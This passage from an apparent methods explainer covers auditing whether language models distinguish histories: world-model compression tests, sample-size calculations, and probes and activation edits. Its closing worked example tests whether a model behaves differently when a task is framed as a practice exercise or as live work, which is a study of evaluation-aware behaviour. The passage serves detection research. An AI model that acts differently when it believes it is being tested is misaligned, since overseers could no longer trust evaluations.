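- **Distinction** uses two routes to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only that route. Precision starts from the continuations that separate the two routes for the model, and is the share of them that the true rules also separate in the same way.

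| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi rides, shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi rides, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91 percent of cases, but neither result shows the gaps in the table.

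Recall is the most direct measure of whether a model keeps required distinctions. Vafa and colleagues checked these distinctions using continuations of up to five turns, and the model trained on random walks kept essentially all of them. But about half the time, it wrongly treated routes to the same state as different. Its compression score would have been perfect if they had used only single-turn continuations.

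The scores also matched how well the models handled detours. When random legal detours replaced 75 percent of the turns, the random-walk model completed 74 percent of its rides legally, while the other two taxi models completed none. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for recall.

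### What a failed comparison leaves open

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi models were far from recovering the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) found a good map in the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 percent of the time.

They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model failed the test on 94 of them, but in all 146 the correct shared intersection could be read from its activations after both routes. The errors came later in the ride, when the taxi had made many turns and was still far from its goal. This situation is rare in training, and in it the signal for the taxi's position weakens and signals for other intersections interfere. Moving the goal farther away while keeping the initial routes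 the same lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the shared intersection was still readable in 99.8 percent of cases.

A failed comparison proves that the model's states after the two routes differ in a way that affects its output, but not that they represent different taxi locations. The transformer stores each route in full, so any difference between the routes could push a later probability across the 0.01 threshold. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation also accounts for only some of the failures, because strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. Nor does it apply to every model, since only 12.7 percent of intersections were as easy to read in the one trained on shortest paths.

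Other researchers use compression to compare training methods. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for longer and got 0.65 with ordinary next-token training, 0.64 when the model also predicted several tokens ahead, and 0.71 when it also predicted its own next vector. Some later versions of the test compare activations instead of continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of final-layer vectors for routes that share a position and a goal. On random graphs, this similarity rose from 0.29 with next-token training to 0.44 with training to predict four tokens at once. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap between sets of active neurons. Similar activations needn't produce similar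 behaviour, so these versions belong with the probes in the fourth step.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to learning. The researchers trained models further on small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the state, then checked whether histories that lead to the same state got the same answers and histories that lead to different states got different ones. Models trained on Othello tended to give the same answers for different boards with the same legal next moves. A distinction that a model keeps for one task may therefore not carry over to a new task.

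### Choosing a standard and pairs of histories

The shortest-path taxi models show why an audit has to begin with a standard. A shortest path omits most legal turns, so a perfect predictor of such rides would give those turns a probability near zero. Distinction recall would count this as a failure, because the metric's standard is the street map, not the training data. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that training on strong chess games similarly gives a model no way to tell illegal moves from merely bad ones.

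The argument that a model must distinguish two histories depends on the standard used. If the standard is the training data, the auditor has to show that merging the histories would add more loss than the model actually incurs. If it is a task, the auditor has to show that no single plan is good enough after both histories. If it is the model's own behaviour, the auditor establishes the requirement by measurement, and it applies only to that model. It also matters whether the standard concerns the environment, the agent or the two together, since Baltieri and colleagues showed that these group histories differently.

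An argument of this kind can prove that every model meeting the standard keeps the distinction, but the auditor has to measure separately whether a given model meets the standard.

If the two histories in a pair differ in length, formality or subject as well as in the fact of interest, any of these could explain a difference in the model's behaviour. The model's own earlier replies are part of the history, so the auditor should insert the same replies in both histories instead of letting the model write new ones. Control pairs, which differ in wording but not in the fact of interest, show how much the model's behaviour varies with wording alone.

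### How many samples?

Suppose a model does something in 2 percent of runs after one history and 1 percent after the other. The usual formula for comparing two rates p and q gives the number of runs needed per history:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). The required number of runs per history, n, is about 200 for rates of 20 and 10 percent, 2,300 for 2 and 1 percent, and 23,500 for 0.2 and 0.1 percent.

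An auditor who compares 20 unrelated behaviours in this way has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm risk among the 20 comparisons keeps the overall risk at 5 percent but raises the 2,300 to about 4,400.

These numbers apply to only one pair of histories, even if they come from thousands of runs. To support a claim about the fact in general, the auditor should test many pairs with different wording and check whether the difference is consistent across them.

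If the model's behaviour differs reliably between the two histories, the lower bound on memory from behaviour proves that its state differs too, up to the chosen risk of a false alarm. A transformer's stored keys and values differ anyway, so the new information in that case is that the difference affects its behaviour.

With an open model, the auditor can read token probabilities directly instead of sampling. But a transformer's probabilities almost always differ slightly between two texts, so the auditor has to compare the difference with the differences in the control pairs.

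### Why behaviour can't prove absence

If the behaviour appears in 23 of 2,300 runs after each history, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points. Any difference is therefore probably smaller than about 0.6 points, but no finite number of runs brings that limit to zero.

Vafa and colleagues note the same asymmetry in their compression test. A continuation that the model accepts after one route but not the other proves a failure, but sampling can miss every such continuation, so it can only overestimate the score. If 1 percent of continuations would expose a difference, 30 samples miss all of them 74 percent of the time.

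More runs also don't help if the follow-up text doesn't reveal the difference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token follow-ups, and the model might behave differently after only one of them. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025), which develops formal tests of whether two distributions over strings match, also has to truncate the infinite set of strings to make testing practical.

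Searching for follow-ups that separate two histories works better than waiting for them to occur. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and looked for legal sequences of moves that would make a model reply illegally. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when its opponent played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the opponent chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible, the model made an illegal move in 97 percent of games. An auditor can search in the same way, but should confirm any difference on fresh runs, because a search also finds differences that are due to chance.

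A claim that a distinction is absent should name the follow-ups it covers. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) defines two histories as equivalent relative to a fixed set of controllers, which are simple agents with limited memory, if none of them can tell the histories apart by interacting with the environment. Adding controllers can split a class of equivalent histories but never merge two classes. The corresponding audit claim is that a given set of follow-ups revealed no difference above a given size.

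Inspecting a model's state can sometimes prove that it has lost a distinction, which testing its behaviour can't. For example, if an agent discards its history and continues from a written summary, two histories that produce identical summaries leave it in the same state, so it can't distinguish them whatever the follow-up.

### Finding the information and changing it

As the results on hidden Markov models showed, a probe's success is little evidence of what a network learned in training unless the probe outperforms both the same probe on an untrained network and a classifier trained on the raw text. The raw text is an even stronger baseline for pairs of prompts, because it contains the words that mark the difference. The auditor should fit both the probe and a text-only classifier on some wordings and score them on others.

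The auditor also has to choose the strength of the regularisation carefully. Emneby and colleagues found that a stronger penalty steadily worsened the probe's readout, while the error after steering first fell and then rose. They recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest error after steering. The auditor then has to run the final intervention on other histories, so that the probe isn't confirmed on the same data used to select it. Applying their advice to a yes-or-no label is an extrapolation.

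An intervention is most convincing when it tests a prediction specific enough to fail. Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one turn from its goal, then changed the position encoded in the model to a different intersection, also one turn from the goal but in another direction. If the model uses the encoded position, it should choose the turn that would be right from the new intersection. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 0 percent without the edit and 8 percent with the features of random intersections. They had used the same 200 cases to set the strength of the edit, but over all 24,877 suitable cases, the edit still raised the average probability of the predicted turn from 10 to 57 percent.

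The edit should also keep activations within their normal range, because extreme values can trigger pathways that the network doesn't otherwise use. Emneby and colleagues limited this risk in Llama-2-7B by copying values from other runs. X added a random activation of the same magnitude as a control, to measure how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the output.

### An exercise and a real job

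An auditor can, for example, give a model two versions of a conversation that starts with a request to check a list of invoices for duplicate payments. One version opens with "This is a practice exercise" and the other with "This is a live work task". The rest is identical, including a fixed reply that lists two duplicates and a follow-up question about whether the list is ready to send. For each version, the auditor counts how often the model recommends that a second person check the list.

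Whether a model must distinguish exercises from real jobs depends on which of the three standards is applied. In training data, exercises may lead to marks and real jobs to payments, so a perfect predictor would have to remember the difference. If the task is to give equally careful help in both cases, it doesn't require the distinction. The model's own behaviour requires it only if the measured rates differ between the two cases.

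Suppose the model makes the recommendation in 23 of 2,300 runs after the exercise opening and 46 of 2,300 after the work opening. If chance were the only cause, a gap this large would appear about once in 200 such comparisons. The auditor now predicts that giving the exercise history the probe's typical work value will raise the rate from 1 to 2 percent. Checking this takes about 2,300 more runs with the edit and as many without it. The possible results support different conclusions:

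| Result | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The rates differ reliably | The model state differs, and the difference affects this behaviour | Whether the cause is the exercise label or just a word such as "live" |
| They differ across many wordings, but not in control pairs | The effect follows the contrast between exercises and real work | Whether the model links it to evaluation, or only to how serious the request sounds |
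| The rates don't differ reliably | Any effect on this behaviour is probably small | Other behaviours, other follow-ups, and what the model stores |
| The probe beats both controls on new wordings | The trained network makes the information easy to read at that place | Whether the output depends on it |
| The edit raises the rate to about 2 percent, and random edits don't | The model uses that direction for this behaviour | Whether it also uses other routes, and what else the direction encodes |
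| The edit raises the rate to 10 percent | The direction affects the behaviour, but the prediction was wrong | What the edit changed besides the label |
| The edit has no effect | The edit didn't control this behaviour at that layer and position | Whether the model uses the information elsewhere |

If the rates match and the probe does no better than its controls, the audit has found no sign that the model keeps the distinction. But the opening sentence is still in the model's context, so a later question about whether the invoices were real could immediately produce different answers.
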